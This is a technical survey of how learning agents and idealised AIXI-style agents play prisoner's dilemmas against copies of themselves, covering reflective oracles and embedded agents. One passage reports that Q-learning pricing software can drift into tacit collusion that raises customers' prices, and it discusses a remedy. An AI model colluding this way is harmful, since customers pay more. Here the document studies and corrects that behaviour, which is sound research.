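Researchers have tested Q-learners against each other since the 1990s. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied how much history a learner received, whether it stored its estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how long it continued to explore. All of the learners learned to play optimally against tit for tat. Playing another Q-learner was harder because the opponent was also learning, so its behavior kept changing. The learners that did best had longer histories, used tables and explored for longer. Because these players could remember and respond to earlier moves, any cooperation between them might have come from rewarding and punishing each other.

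Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, ruled out that explanation by using learners with no memory of earlier moves. Two identical ε-greedy Q-learners each have $2, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a fixed percentage, and the players divide it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. If the pool grows by a third, the payoffs match those in the twin dilemma except for the unit and zero point.

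The researchers ran the game repeatedly for different growth rates of the pool, with an exploration rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05. The learners settled on mutual defection only when the pool grew slowly. When it grew faster, they went through irregular cycles in which they mostly cooperated. The programs had no way to retaliate, and each experimented at random independently.

While both learners prefer cooperation, each occasionally tries defection and gets nearly the highest payoff, so its estimate for defection slowly rises. Eventually one learner's estimate for defection overtakes its estimate for cooperation, and it starts defecting in most rounds. Its partner now gets almost nothing from cooperating and soon switches too. Mutual defection yields a low payoff, and because both learners defect in nearly every round, their estimates for defection fall quickly. Neither tries cooperation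 often enough to learn how little it yields against a defector, so their estimates for cooperation stay high. Before long both prefer cooperation again, and the cycle repeats.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the learners' estimates *spontaneous coupling*. To analyse it, they replace the random updates with a smooth average flow, which is a good approximation when each update is small. They also assume both learners start with the same estimates. They prove that if exploration is frequent enough, the learners always end up preferring defection. If it is less frequent, the result depends on the starting estimates, and some lead to a state in which the learners prefer cooperation at least half the time.

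For the payoffs of the twin dilemma, their formula gives a critical exploration rate of about 0.29. With ε at 0.1, learners in the cooperative state prefer cooperation about 94% of the time and average about 1.89 points a round, compared with 1.05 if they settle on defection.

The learners don't notice that defection scores better than cooperation because each keeps only one average for defection, which combines two phases of play. In this state, a little under half of a learner's defections are experiments against a cooperating partner, and these average 2.9. The rest happen while both prefer defection and average 1.1. The combined average is about 1.89, which is no better than cooperation, even though defecting was better in both phases.

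Two learners that prefer the same move but explore at the critical rate make the same move in exactly 75% of rounds, which is the point at which EDT starts to recommend cooperation for these payoffs. The same match holds for every growth rate in Banchio and Mantegazza's game, because their condition for a cooperative state is the same as Lewis's condition for the decision theories to disagree. So these learners can cooperate under the same condition as an EDT agent, even though they estimate the values of actions in the way that Bell and colleagues describe. This doesn't contradict the theorem about ratifiable policies, which applies only to learners whose policies converge.

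The result has limits. Learners that start with low enough estimates for cooperation settle permanently on defection. If the two learners start with different estimates, the model's dynamics become chaotic, although Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations still show similar average behaviour. Learners with different exploration rates are not exact copies, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) studies them with numerical simulations.

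### What happens if the learner can work out its alternatives

Banchio and Mantegazza treat coupling as a fault because they are mainly concerned with pricing software, where cooperation between sellers raises prices for customers. In one of their examples, two firms can charge $0.50 or $2. Each earns $1 if both charge the high price and $0.625 if both charge the low one. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns $1.25 and the other earns nothing, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Firms that update only the estimate for the price they charged can keep charging $2.

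Their remedy is to update both estimates after every round. The learner works out what the action it didn't take would have earned against the opponent's actual move, and updates that action's estimate accordingly. In the pricing example, both firms then end up charging $0.50. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate learns its dominant strategy in any game where every player has one, provided that every player keeps trying all its actions.

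This extra knowledge lowers copies' scores in the twin dilemma. A learner that holds its copy's actual move fixed always finds, as a CDT agent does, that defecting would have earned one point more than cooperating. Two such learners exploring at a rate of 0.1 average 1.05 points, whereas they might have averaged 1.89 without working out what the other move would have earned.

Learning about the opponent can also lead to defection. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguish learners that ignore other agents from learners that estimate a value for each combination of moves and try to learn the other players' strategies. If a learner of the second kind knows all four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and treats its opponent's move as independent of its own, it defects whatever it believes about the opponent. It would defect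 even against a copy whose moves had matched its own in every round.

### Accounting for the copy's learning

A more ambitious approach, often called opponent shaping, is to predict how the other player's policy will change and choose one's own policy accordingly. This makes no difference in a single-round game with these payoffs. The copy is about to lower its probability of cooperating because defection earns it one point more whatever the learner does. The learner can't affect that update, so it still measures a slope of −1 and still defects.

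In a repeated game with memory, the learner can influence what its copy learns. If the learner plays tit for tat, its copy loses 1 point by cooperating now but gains 2 in the next round. If the copy values next-round points more than half as much as current ones, it learns to cooperate. But the copies then cooperate because of later rounds, which the one-shot game doesn't have.

A different change to the learning rule can produce cooperation even in a single-round game. In self-play, engineers often train one network to play both sides. The usual update credits each side's reward to that side's own move. Each side then contributes an estimated slope of −1, so the network learns to defect against itself. Since the same *q* produced both moves, engineers could also credit each player's reward to its copy's move. The copy's move contributes +2, so the estimated slope becomes +1 and the network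 learns to cooperate. This update requires the learner to observe the other player's move and treat it as a product of its own policy, but a model-free learner cannot determine from its estimates when the move is such a product.

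## Does an agent that can represent its copy cooperate with it?

Being able to represent its copy is not enough to make an agent cooperate with it. AIXI and model-free learners, which defect, lack this ability because AIXI has no hypothesis that contains its actual copy and a model-free learner has no hypotheses at all. In 2015, researchers mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, designed a relative of AIXI that can consider worlds containing other agents just like itself. It can describe its copy correctly, down to the program the copy runs, and predict the copy's move, but it still defects in a single twin prisoner's dilemma.

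### Why AIXI is not on its own list

AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below. A looser standard, *limit computability*, requires only a program whose guesses eventually converge on the right value, even if nobody can tell when they are close. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI doesn't meet even this looser standard. AIXI therefore cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015). An agent that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward can be limit computable, but a program may still be unable to approach its policy from below, so limit computability doesn't guarantee that AIXI can model the agent.

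Giving AIXI more computing power doesn't help it predict its copy. If it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, it could predict every ordinary program. But its copy would have a halting oracle too, and a halting oracle can't always tell whether a machine that uses one will stop. Fallenstein and colleagues explain that, in general, a predictor of this kind needs more computing power than the environment it predicts, and two copies can't each have more than the other.

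The same difficulty appears if we try to fix the lists by hand. Suppose two Bayesian players, Row and Column, start with the same list of simple policies that the other might follow. To find its best reply, Column has to work through every policy on its list, so its own policy is usually more complicated than any of them and isn't on Row's list. If we add it, Row's beliefs change, and so does its best policy. Row's new policy isn't on Column's list. If we add it there, Column's policy changes too, so the version of it on Row's list is out of date and we have to fix that list again.

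If the players skipped the lists and ran each other's programs instead, Row would simulate Column simulating Row, and neither would ever reach a decision. The game theorist Ken Binmore observed that a universal machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

### The grain of truth problem

These failures matter because of a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. It covers infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. Each player believes that the others choose independently, and maximizes its expected discounted payoff given its beliefs. Those beliefs must also meet a condition, which holds if they contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the policies the others are really following. The players then learn to predict each other, and for any small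 ε, their play almost surely comes to closely resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium from some point on, where no player could gain more than ε by changing its policy.

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class. Small classes with this property are easy to find, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes a policy that never defects first. A player who believes its opponent follows one of these policies does best by following one itself, whatever probability it assigns to each.

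Once tit for tat is added, the class can lack the policy a player should follow. Suppose a player defects first because it expects its opponent to defect soon. The opponent will defect in the next round whether it follows tit for tat or one of the unforgiving policies. If the player cooperates in that round, it loses 1 point, but a tit-for-tat opponent will then return to cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.9, the player gains 8 points overall against tit for tat and loses 1 against an unforgiving opponent, so it should cooperate if it gives tit for tat a weight above 1/9. But no policy in the enlarged class does this, because tit for tat never defects first and the others never return to cooperation.

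### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that can close the loop. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines it for programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle takes a program *M* and a number *p* and answers whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. It must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias.

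The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the threshold where a random answer is allowed.

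A program can use the oracle to predict another program without running it. It queries the oracle on whether the probability of a given output is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty queries narrow the probability to a range about a millionth wide. This works even if the other program uses the same method to predict the first, since neither simulates the other.

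Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these demands for a finite set of queries that refer only to each other and consult the oracle a limited number of times. They turn the queries into a finite game in which an equilibrium gives the oracle's answer probabilities. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly with random moves, so suitable probabilities always exist. The game for the contrary program above needs only three players. The first player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering yes. The first player earns 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the first player earns 1 if the second player chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. The third player plays a version of matching pennies against the second, with payoffs that force the second player to use the same probability as the first. At equilibrium, that probability must be one half.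 A more abstract argument covers all queries together.

That argument gives no method for finding the answers, but Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that finds them in the limit. It numbers all possible queries. At stage *k*, it has a table of answer probabilities for the first *k* queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps and rejects the table if an answer contradicts what the programs have done so far. If the table passes, the algorithm adds another query and uses finer rounding. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different table.

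The search can always continue because a true reflective oracle exists and rounded versions of it pass every check. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm returns to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers converge. However, it cannot determine whether an early answer will need revision. At least one reflective oracle is therefore limit-computable, though not all are, and no program can compute one outright. Reflective oracles also can't in general serve as halting oracles, because their random answers hide too much information.

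### Reflective AIXI in a single game

Reflective AIXI differs from AIXI in its list of candidate environments, which contains all the programs that can consult a particular reflective oracle. Some of these programs may never produce an output, and the oracle assigns the missing probability to possible outputs in a consistent way. Leike and colleagues prove that the weighted average of all these environments is itself on the list, and that an agent can follow a best policy for that average using only the same oracle. The list therefore includes environments that contain a second reflective AIXI.

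The agent needs the oracle to choose its action as well as to make predictions. Approximate calculation can't always reveal the better of two actions, because it may never settle whether they are exactly tied. Instead, the agent describes a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

$$P(E=1)=\tfrac12\,\bigl[\,V(\text{cooperate})-V(\text{defect})+1\,\bigr]$$

where the values *V* are on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, cooperates if the answer is yes, and defects if it is no. When the two actions are tied, either is a best action, so it does no harm if the oracle answers at random.

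Two such agents defect against each other in the twin dilemma when they know the game and each other's programs. Fallenstein and colleagues build the agent as a causal decision theorist. To evaluate an action, it considers what would happen if its own output were replaced by that action while the rest of the world ran as before, including the copy, which runs the same program and consults the same oracle. If the copy cooperates with probability *q*, then after dividing the payoffs by 3, cooperating is worth 2*q*/3 and defecting is worth (1 + 2*q*)/3. The difference is −1/3, so *E* outputs 1 with probability 1/3. The oracle must therefore return "no", and the agent defects. The copy makes the same query and also defects, so each gets 1 point.

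This calculation gives the same answer for every *q*, so the ability to predict the copy makes no difference. Suppose instead that the agent replaced the output of *both* programs when it considered an action. Cooperating would then be worth 2/3 and defecting 1/3, so *E* would output 1 with probability 2/3, the oracle would return yes, and both copies would cooperate. The two designs use the same oracle and the same description of the copy, and differ only in what they hold fixed when the agent considers an action.

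More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the move probabilities of such agents form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. For every Nash equilibrium, there is also a reflective oracle that produces it. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so the agents defect with any reflective oracle.

In other clone games, the outcome can depend on the choice of oracle. Exact copies ask the same question and therefore have the same probability of each answer, so in equilibrium they must both follow the same policy. Bell and colleagues call these policies ratifiable. In the game that rewards copies only for making different moves, the oracle gives each copy either answer with probability one half. Its answers are independent even when two agents ask the same question, so the copies' moves differ half the time although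 their policies match. In the game where both choosing A earns a higher reward than both choosing B and a mismatch earns nothing, some oracles lead the copies to choose A and others leave them choosing B.

### Learning over many games

Agents in repeated games may have to learn the other players' policies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) builds a class of policies that satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. The class contains every policy that a program can follow with the help of a given reflective oracle, including all computable policies. It also contains a mixed policy that gives every member positive weight, and a player can use it as a prior for each opponent. Bayesian players with this prior come to play approximately like an ε-Nash equilibrium in a known, infinitely repeated game. Leike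 and colleagues had said, without proving it, that this result followed from their own construction, and they thought each player had to know the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues show that players don't need to know this.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar, for example, listed four attractive properties that no class can have together in certain games. The new class lacks one of them, the requirement that every randomizing policy have a deterministic counterpart that makes only moves the original is substantially likely to make. Nachbar's result excludes games in which a player has a dominant move, so it never applied to the prisoner's dilemma.

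In repeated games, copies that converge to a Nash equilibrium may cooperate or defect. Suppose each copy cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Cooperating is worth 2/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the discount factor, and defecting now is worth 3 + *g*/(1 − *g*). Cooperating is at least as good when *g* is one half or more, so mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every *g*, so we can't predict from the theorem alone which equilibrium the copies will reach.

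The prior can decide between them. Suppose *g* is 0.9 and each copy believes that the other follows one of the unforgiving policies, with nearly all the weight on two of them. In the first, the other never defects first, and in the second, it defects from round 10. If the first has a weight of 0.3, both copies cooperate through round 10, see that the other hasn't defected, and continue to cooperate. If it has a weight of 0.1, each copy decides to defect in round 9, before it expects the other to. Each expects this to be worth 12 points from that round on, 3 immediately and then 1 per round, because it doesn't treat its own plan to defect early as a sign that the other has the same plan. But the other defects in round 9 too, so defecting is worth only 10.

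Copies that care very little about later rounds cannot reach cooperation this way. Wyeth and colleagues point out that when the discount factor is close to 0, the players in their theorem approximately play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore defect nearly all the time. In an ε-Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, each copy cooperates with probability at most ε, because each percentage point of cooperation lowers its average payoff by 0.01 points.

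If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth, meaning a prior that gives weight to the true environment, isn't enough to bring them to an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, in which the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. The first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could do so by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But each has a dogmatic prior that, despite containing a grain of truth, makes any departure from its habit look too dangerous to try, so they never approach an equilibrium.

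*Thompson sampling* solves this by adding exploration. The agent draws one environment at random, according to its current weights, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player is making an ε-best response converges to 1. This holds for any computable game, even if the players don't know at the start that other players exist. They may still be wrong about what would happen in situations they never encounter.

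The convergence theorem assumes that the players randomize independently, so it doesn't cover copies that share their random bits. Reflective AIXI also still has the mirror environment among its hypotheses, and a prior that strongly favours that environment could make it cooperate, just as it could with ordinary AIXI. The agent would then be cooperating because it had the wrong account of its copy, even though the right one was available.

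All these results also require the players to share one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people or unrelated machines, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is easier to justify for exact copies, because two copies that use the same program to approximate an oracle approximate the same one.

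### Self-AIXI

Perhaps what is missing is not a model of the copy but a model of the agent itself. Self-AIXI, the variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, is a good test of this idea. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed it to avoid AIXI's exhaustive planning. It has the usual mixture of environments, ξ, and a second mixture, ζ, of policies that it might itself be following. Each action it takes changes the weights in ζ, and each percept changes the weights in ξ. It chooses

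$$a:=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

which is the action with the highest expected reward if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. The agent looks for an improvement only at the present step, and ζ gradually learns from the improved actions.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's if its behaviour meets a technical condition, which they find plausible but don't prove. Their proof also requires ζ to include the agent's own policy, which is a grain of truth problem with only one player. Wyeth and colleagues solve this part with a reflective oracle. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the technical condition by having Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability, which permanently reduces its reward by a small amount. They also describe AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment and directly predicts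 the total reward that will follow each action. Several AIQI agents playing together converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth, so greater learning ability alone doesn't stop a model-free agent from defecting as simpler learners do.

In a single twin dilemma, Self-AIXI's self-model, the mixture ζ, doesn't affect its choice. The mixture affects the value of an action only through the agent's later actions, and a single dilemma has none. Self-AIXI therefore chooses as AIXI would with the same beliefs about its environment.

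When there are more rounds, Self-AIXI's action changes its prediction of what it will do next, but cooperation needs the action to change its prediction of what the copy will do. Suppose ζ gives equal weight to a policy that cooperates with probability 0.9 and one that cooperates with probability 0.1, while ξ gives equal weight to two opponents with the same probabilities. If Self-AIXI cooperates, its prediction that it will cooperate next time rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Its prediction for the copy stays at 0.5 until it sees what the copy did. With a reflective oracle, both mixtures can include Self-AIXI's own program, in ζ as a policy the agent may be following and in ξ as part of an opponent. The agent still cannot use evidence about which policy it is following to learn which opponent it faces.

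Wyeth and colleagues remark in a footnote that Self-AIXI can reason either causally or evidentially, depending on how one reads its definition. One equation in Catt and colleagues' paper averages over policies using the weights the policies had before the action being considered. An agent using this equation would be a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, because it would not treat its choice as evidence about which policy it is following. Wyeth and colleagues think the equation is probably a mistake, since it conflicts with the rest of that paper. In their own definition, the agent updates the weights on the action it is considering, which makes it an evidential decision theorist.

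In the example above, the evidential version makes defection look better. Suppose there are two rounds, which count equally, and the copy's moves don't depend on the agent's. Defecting now gains 1 point in either version. In the causal version, the agent expects to cooperate in the second round with probability 0.5 whatever it does now. In the evidential version, that probability is 0.82 if it cooperates now and 0.18 if it defects. Defecting in the second round also gains 1 point, so in the evidential version defecting now adds another 0.64 points to the agent's expected score. Self-AIXI treats its move as evidence about its own future behaviour but not about its copy's, because it keeps the two in separate mixtures.

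## What changes when an agent predicts its own actions along with the world?

If Self-AIXI combined its beliefs about itself and its surroundings in one mixture, its own cooperation would be evidence that its copy cooperates too. Whether it then cooperates depends on how it uses that evidence in planning and how much weight its prior gives to worlds that contain copies.

### Planning with evidence from one's own acts

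Philosophers usually apply EDT to a single choice. A reinforcement learner makes many choices, so it also has to settle which of its acts count as evidence about which percepts. In 2015, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter extended causal and evidential decision theory to sequences of choices. Their three versions differ in how an agent with history *h* predicts the next percept *e*:

| Version | Prediction | What the agent updates on |
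|---|---|---|
| **Action-evidential** | ρ(*e* \| *h*, *a*) | Its history and the action it is considering now |
| **Policy-evidential** | ρ(*e* \| *h*, π) | Its history and its whole plan π, later actions included |
| **Causal** | ρ(*e* \| *h*, *do*(*a*)) | Percepts only, since it treats its action as an outside intervention |

In a single game the plan contains only one action, so the two evidential versions agree. The earlier agent gives equal weight to two universes, one where each copy cooperates with probability 0.9 and one where each does so with probability 0.1. If it plans evidentially, it expects its copy to make the same move with probability 0.82, so it cooperates. It defects if it plans causally, because it then doesn't treat its own move as evidence about its copy's.

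The evidential versions differ when a later act is linked to an earlier percept. Suppose copies stand in a line. Each receives 2 points if the copy ahead chose to pass them back, and then either passes 2 points to the copy behind or keeps 1 point for itself. These are the payoffs of the twin dilemma, but the agent learns what it has received before it chooses. One copy may leave the line beforehand with 1.8 points. It thinks that either each copy passes with probability 0.9 or each passes with probability 0.1, whatever the copies receive, and that its choice to leave or stay is no evidence about which probability is correct.

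A policy-evidential agent treats a plan to pass as evidence that the copy ahead passed, so that plan is worth 2 × 0.82 = 1.64. A plan to keep the point is worth 1 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.36, and plans that depend on what it receives are worth 1.5. Leaving is worth 1.8, more than any of these plans, so the agent leaves. An action-evidential agent expects 1 point from the copy ahead. It also expects to keep its own point, because by then it will know what it has received. It therefore values staying at 2 and stays, as does a causal agent. But the copy ahead reasoned the same way and kept its point, so the agent gets only 1.

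Meulemans and colleagues build their embedded agents on the action-evidential version because it can lead to cooperation that causal planning rules out, and because it suits today's predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. They leave out policy-evidential theory and FDT because both are hard to formalize in their setting. Wyeth and Hutter, who use the action-evidential rule for their own agent, concede that it is arguably short-sighted, because the agent plans ahead without conditioning on the decisions it intends to make later.

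### Beliefs about whole universes

An embedded agent's mixture ρ predicts both its actions and its percepts. To choose a policy, the agent needs to know what would happen under policies it may not expect to follow. Meulemans and colleagues therefore replace the self-model with a candidate policy π and leave the rest of the mixture alone:

$$\rho^{\pi}(h)=\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\;\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$$

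Here *h*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the history before step *t*. The policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ρ^π is the *embedded best response*.

The agent gains from having a self-model, even though the self-model drops out of the formula, because the weights inside ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*) have already shifted towards the universes that made action *a* likely.

Each universe λ combines a policy π for the agent with an environment ν that includes the copy. (The split assumes that the universe gives every action and percept some probability.) Meulemans and colleagues measure how far a prior *w* links the two parts by

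$$S(\lambda,w)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

They call this the *degree of functional similarity*. In the example with two universes, each universe has weight 1/2, and so do its policy and its environment taken separately. The ratio is 2, so *S* is one bit. If the prior also includes the two mixed universes, in which one player cooperates with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and gives all four universes weight 1/4, then *S* is zero. The average of *S* over the prior is the mutual information between the policy and the environment.

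When *S* is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. This is because each universe's weight starts as a product *w*(π)*w*(ν). An action multiplies the weight by a factor that depends only on π, and a percept multiplies it by a factor that depends only on ν, so the weights remain products after every step. In the four-universe example, cooperating raises the total weight of the two universes with a cooperative agent to 0.9. But the copy is cooperative in only one of those two, so the agent still expects the copy to cooperate with probability 0.5 and defects.

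Meulemans and colleagues point out that the formula for "functional similarity" measures less than its name suggests. A prior that always pairs a cooperative agent with an uncooperative opponent also scores one bit. Under this prior, cooperating is evidence that the other player defects, so the agent has even more reason to defect.

Linking the two parts can also improve predictions. A mixture's total expected error in a universe is at most −log *w*(λ), and a linked prior reduces this bound by *S* compared with a prior that treats the parts as independent. This doesn't guarantee better predictions, since some strongly linked priors give exactly the same predictions as their unlinked counterparts. But on average over the universes in the prior, the linked mixture never predicts worse than the unlinked one.

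### The twin game, once and repeatedly

Suppose an embedded agent gives weight *c* to the hypothesis that the other player runs the agent's own policy, and the rest to the hypothesis that the other player tosses a fair coin. The agent then expects their moves to match with probability (1 + *c*)/2, so it cooperates when *c* is above 1/2. The same threshold applies to the weight AIXI gives its mirror environment.

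Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated version in which the agents care only about the current round and must learn that they are copies. Each agent has a prior over deterministic policies. It gives weight α to the hypothesis that a single policy drawn from this prior controls both players, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that each player's policy is drawn separately. The agents share the same prior and tie-breaking rule, so their moves always match.

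Let *m*ₖ be the prior probability that a policy drawn in this way defects for *k* rounds against an opponent who is also defecting. If the players are copies, one draw has to produce that behaviour, which has probability *m*ₖ. If they are independent, two draws have to, which has probability *m*ₖ². After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the odds that they are copies are therefore α to (1 − α)*m*ₖ, and the agent switches to cooperation once

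$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

At the start *m*₀ is 1, so α would have to exceed one half. The required α falls as matched moves accumulate. For example, suppose α is 0.1, 5% of the prior weight is on policies that defect as long as the other player does, and half of the remaining policies drop out each round because they would have cooperated.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Weight on "copy" | Next move of both |
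|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.17 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.28 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

The agents never experiment, since defecting is the best move in each of the first four rounds. They still learn from it because each was unsure what the other would do. From the fifth round on, both cooperate, because matched cooperation can't lower the weight on "copy". But *m*ₖ never falls below 0.05 in this example, so two agents with α below about 0.048 defect forever.

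Meulemans and colleagues also give a decoupled agent the matching beliefs. It puts weight α on the mirror environment, which copies its move, and the rest on independent opponents. It cooperates at the same threshold and in the same round as the agent that predicts its own actions. Including itself in its world-model therefore gives an agent a correct explanation of why the moves match, but doesn't make it cooperate any sooner in this game. They argue that the real advantage is in justifying a large α, since a large weight on copies follows from a preference for simple worlds, whereas a large weight on the mirror looks ad hoc.

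### Is mutual defection still an equilibrium?

Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* to describe where embedded agents end up. Each agent's policy must be an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs must correctly predict what actually happens. In the approximate version, the beliefs need only come within ε of the true probabilities. In both versions, the beliefs can be wrong about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

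Their main convergence theorem applies to the same repeated games as Kalai and Lehrer's. Each agent's mixture must give every possible history some probability and have a grain of truth, which now covers the agent's own policy as well as the other players'. Then, for any ε, there is a time after which the agents play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε. Both the pair that switches to cooperation in round five and the pair that defects forever meet these conditions.

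The subjective definition lets each agent have its own view of what would follow from an unexpected move, while an *embedded equilibrium* requires the agents to share one. This shared view is a distribution *q* that describes how the agents' policies might depend on each other, perhaps because the agents are kin or because a designer used one program twice. The predictions come from actual play for moves the agents make, and from *q* for moves they never make.

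In the twin dilemma, let *x* be the probability, according to *q*, that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *y* the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. If both players defect, each gets 1 and would expect 2*x* from cooperating instead, so mutual defection is an embedded equilibrium when *x* is at most one half. If both cooperate, each gets 2 and would expect 1 + 2*y* from defecting instead, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium when *y* is at most one half.

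If *q* makes the moves match perfectly, then *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, and only cooperation is an equilibrium. But if *q* treats the players as independent and gives each a 10% chance of cooperating, then *x* and *y* are both 0.1, and both outcomes are equilibria. Cooperation is still an equilibrium because an agent that considers defecting predicts its partner's move from *q*, which gives a 90% chance of defection, instead of from how the partner actually plays. So cooperation being an embedded equilibrium doesn't show that the agents are alike.

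Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable *q*. Every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria are not embedded. Agents that all have the same mixture come to play approximately an embedded equilibrium. Exact copies with the same prior meet this condition, but the condition doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents also have to learn their payoffs, any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, belongs to some subjective embedded equilibrium, so the definition rules out almost nothing. Each agent only needs dogmatic beliefs about what would happen if it departed from its policy. The same holds for decoupled agents. The researchers conclude that such agents need to explore, and leave adapting methods such as Thompson sampling to linked beliefs for future work.

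### Conditioning on an act the agent expects not to take

A consequence of the convergence theorem is that an embedded agent becomes nearly certain of its own next move as its predictions become accurate. To evaluate the other move, it has to condition on an action it expects not to take, so its estimate depends on the small weight it still gives to universes in which it takes that action.

Let *s* be the share of this remaining weight on universes where the copy makes the same unexpected move. An agent that expects mutual defection values defecting at about 1 and cooperating at 2*s*. An agent that expects mutual cooperation values cooperating at about 2 and defecting at *s* + 3(1 − *s*), or 3 − 2*s*. In both cases, the agent cooperates only if *s* is above one half. The size of the remaining weight makes no difference, whether it is one part in a hundred or one in a billion.

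The remaining weight could include universes in which the shared program changes its behaviour this round, which would change both moves, and universes in which a stray hardware error flips only one machine's output. Suppose an agent that has defected for a long time gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a change in the shared program and 1 in 2,000 to an error in its own machine. Then *s* is 1/6, cooperating is worth only 1/3 of a point, and the agent defects. If it thinks such errors happen once in a million moves, *s* is about 0.99 and it cooperates. Two agents could agree that they are copies and will almost certainly defect, and still choose differently because they have different beliefs about rare hardware faults.

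Meulemans and colleagues handle the formal side of the problem with a condition called a *grain of uncertainty*. The mixture must give positive probability to every history and to every action that could follow it, so that the agent never divides by zero. They note that including a single universe in which everything happens at random is enough. But the condition does not constrain *s*, and that random universe illustrates why this matters.

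Suppose an agent expects mutual cooperation and assigns all its remaining probability to the random universe. If it defects, it must be in the random universe, where its copy cooperates half the time, so defecting is worth exactly 2. Cooperating is worth slightly less than 2, because the universe might, with tiny probability, be random and the copy might defect. The agent therefore defects, contrary to its own expectation. If it had expected mutual defection, cooperating would have been worth exactly 1 and defecting slightly more. With these payoffs, the easiest way to satisfy the condition makes the agent defect in both cases, though the difference in value is tiny.

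The same gap appears in the exact version of the equilibrium, where an agent may be certain of its move. Meulemans and colleagues fill in the missing probabilities by taking a limit. In their example, an agent believes that both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and ε shrinks to zero. For every positive ε, the agent expects the other player to defect if it does, so cooperation is its best response. But we could instead assign probability ε to the agent defecting alone. The limit is still certain mutual cooperation, but the agent now expects a payoff of 3 from defecting. Both ways of assigning ε are consistent with everything the agent will ever observe while it cooperates.

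The defector with a 1 in 2,000 error rate could cooperate to test whether its unexpected act came from an error in its own machine or a change in the shared program. If its copy cooperated in the same round, a change in the shared program, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, would be 400 times as likely as independent errors in both machines, with a probability of 1 in 4,000,000. However, an agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to run this test.

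### Does a preference for simple worlds favour copies?

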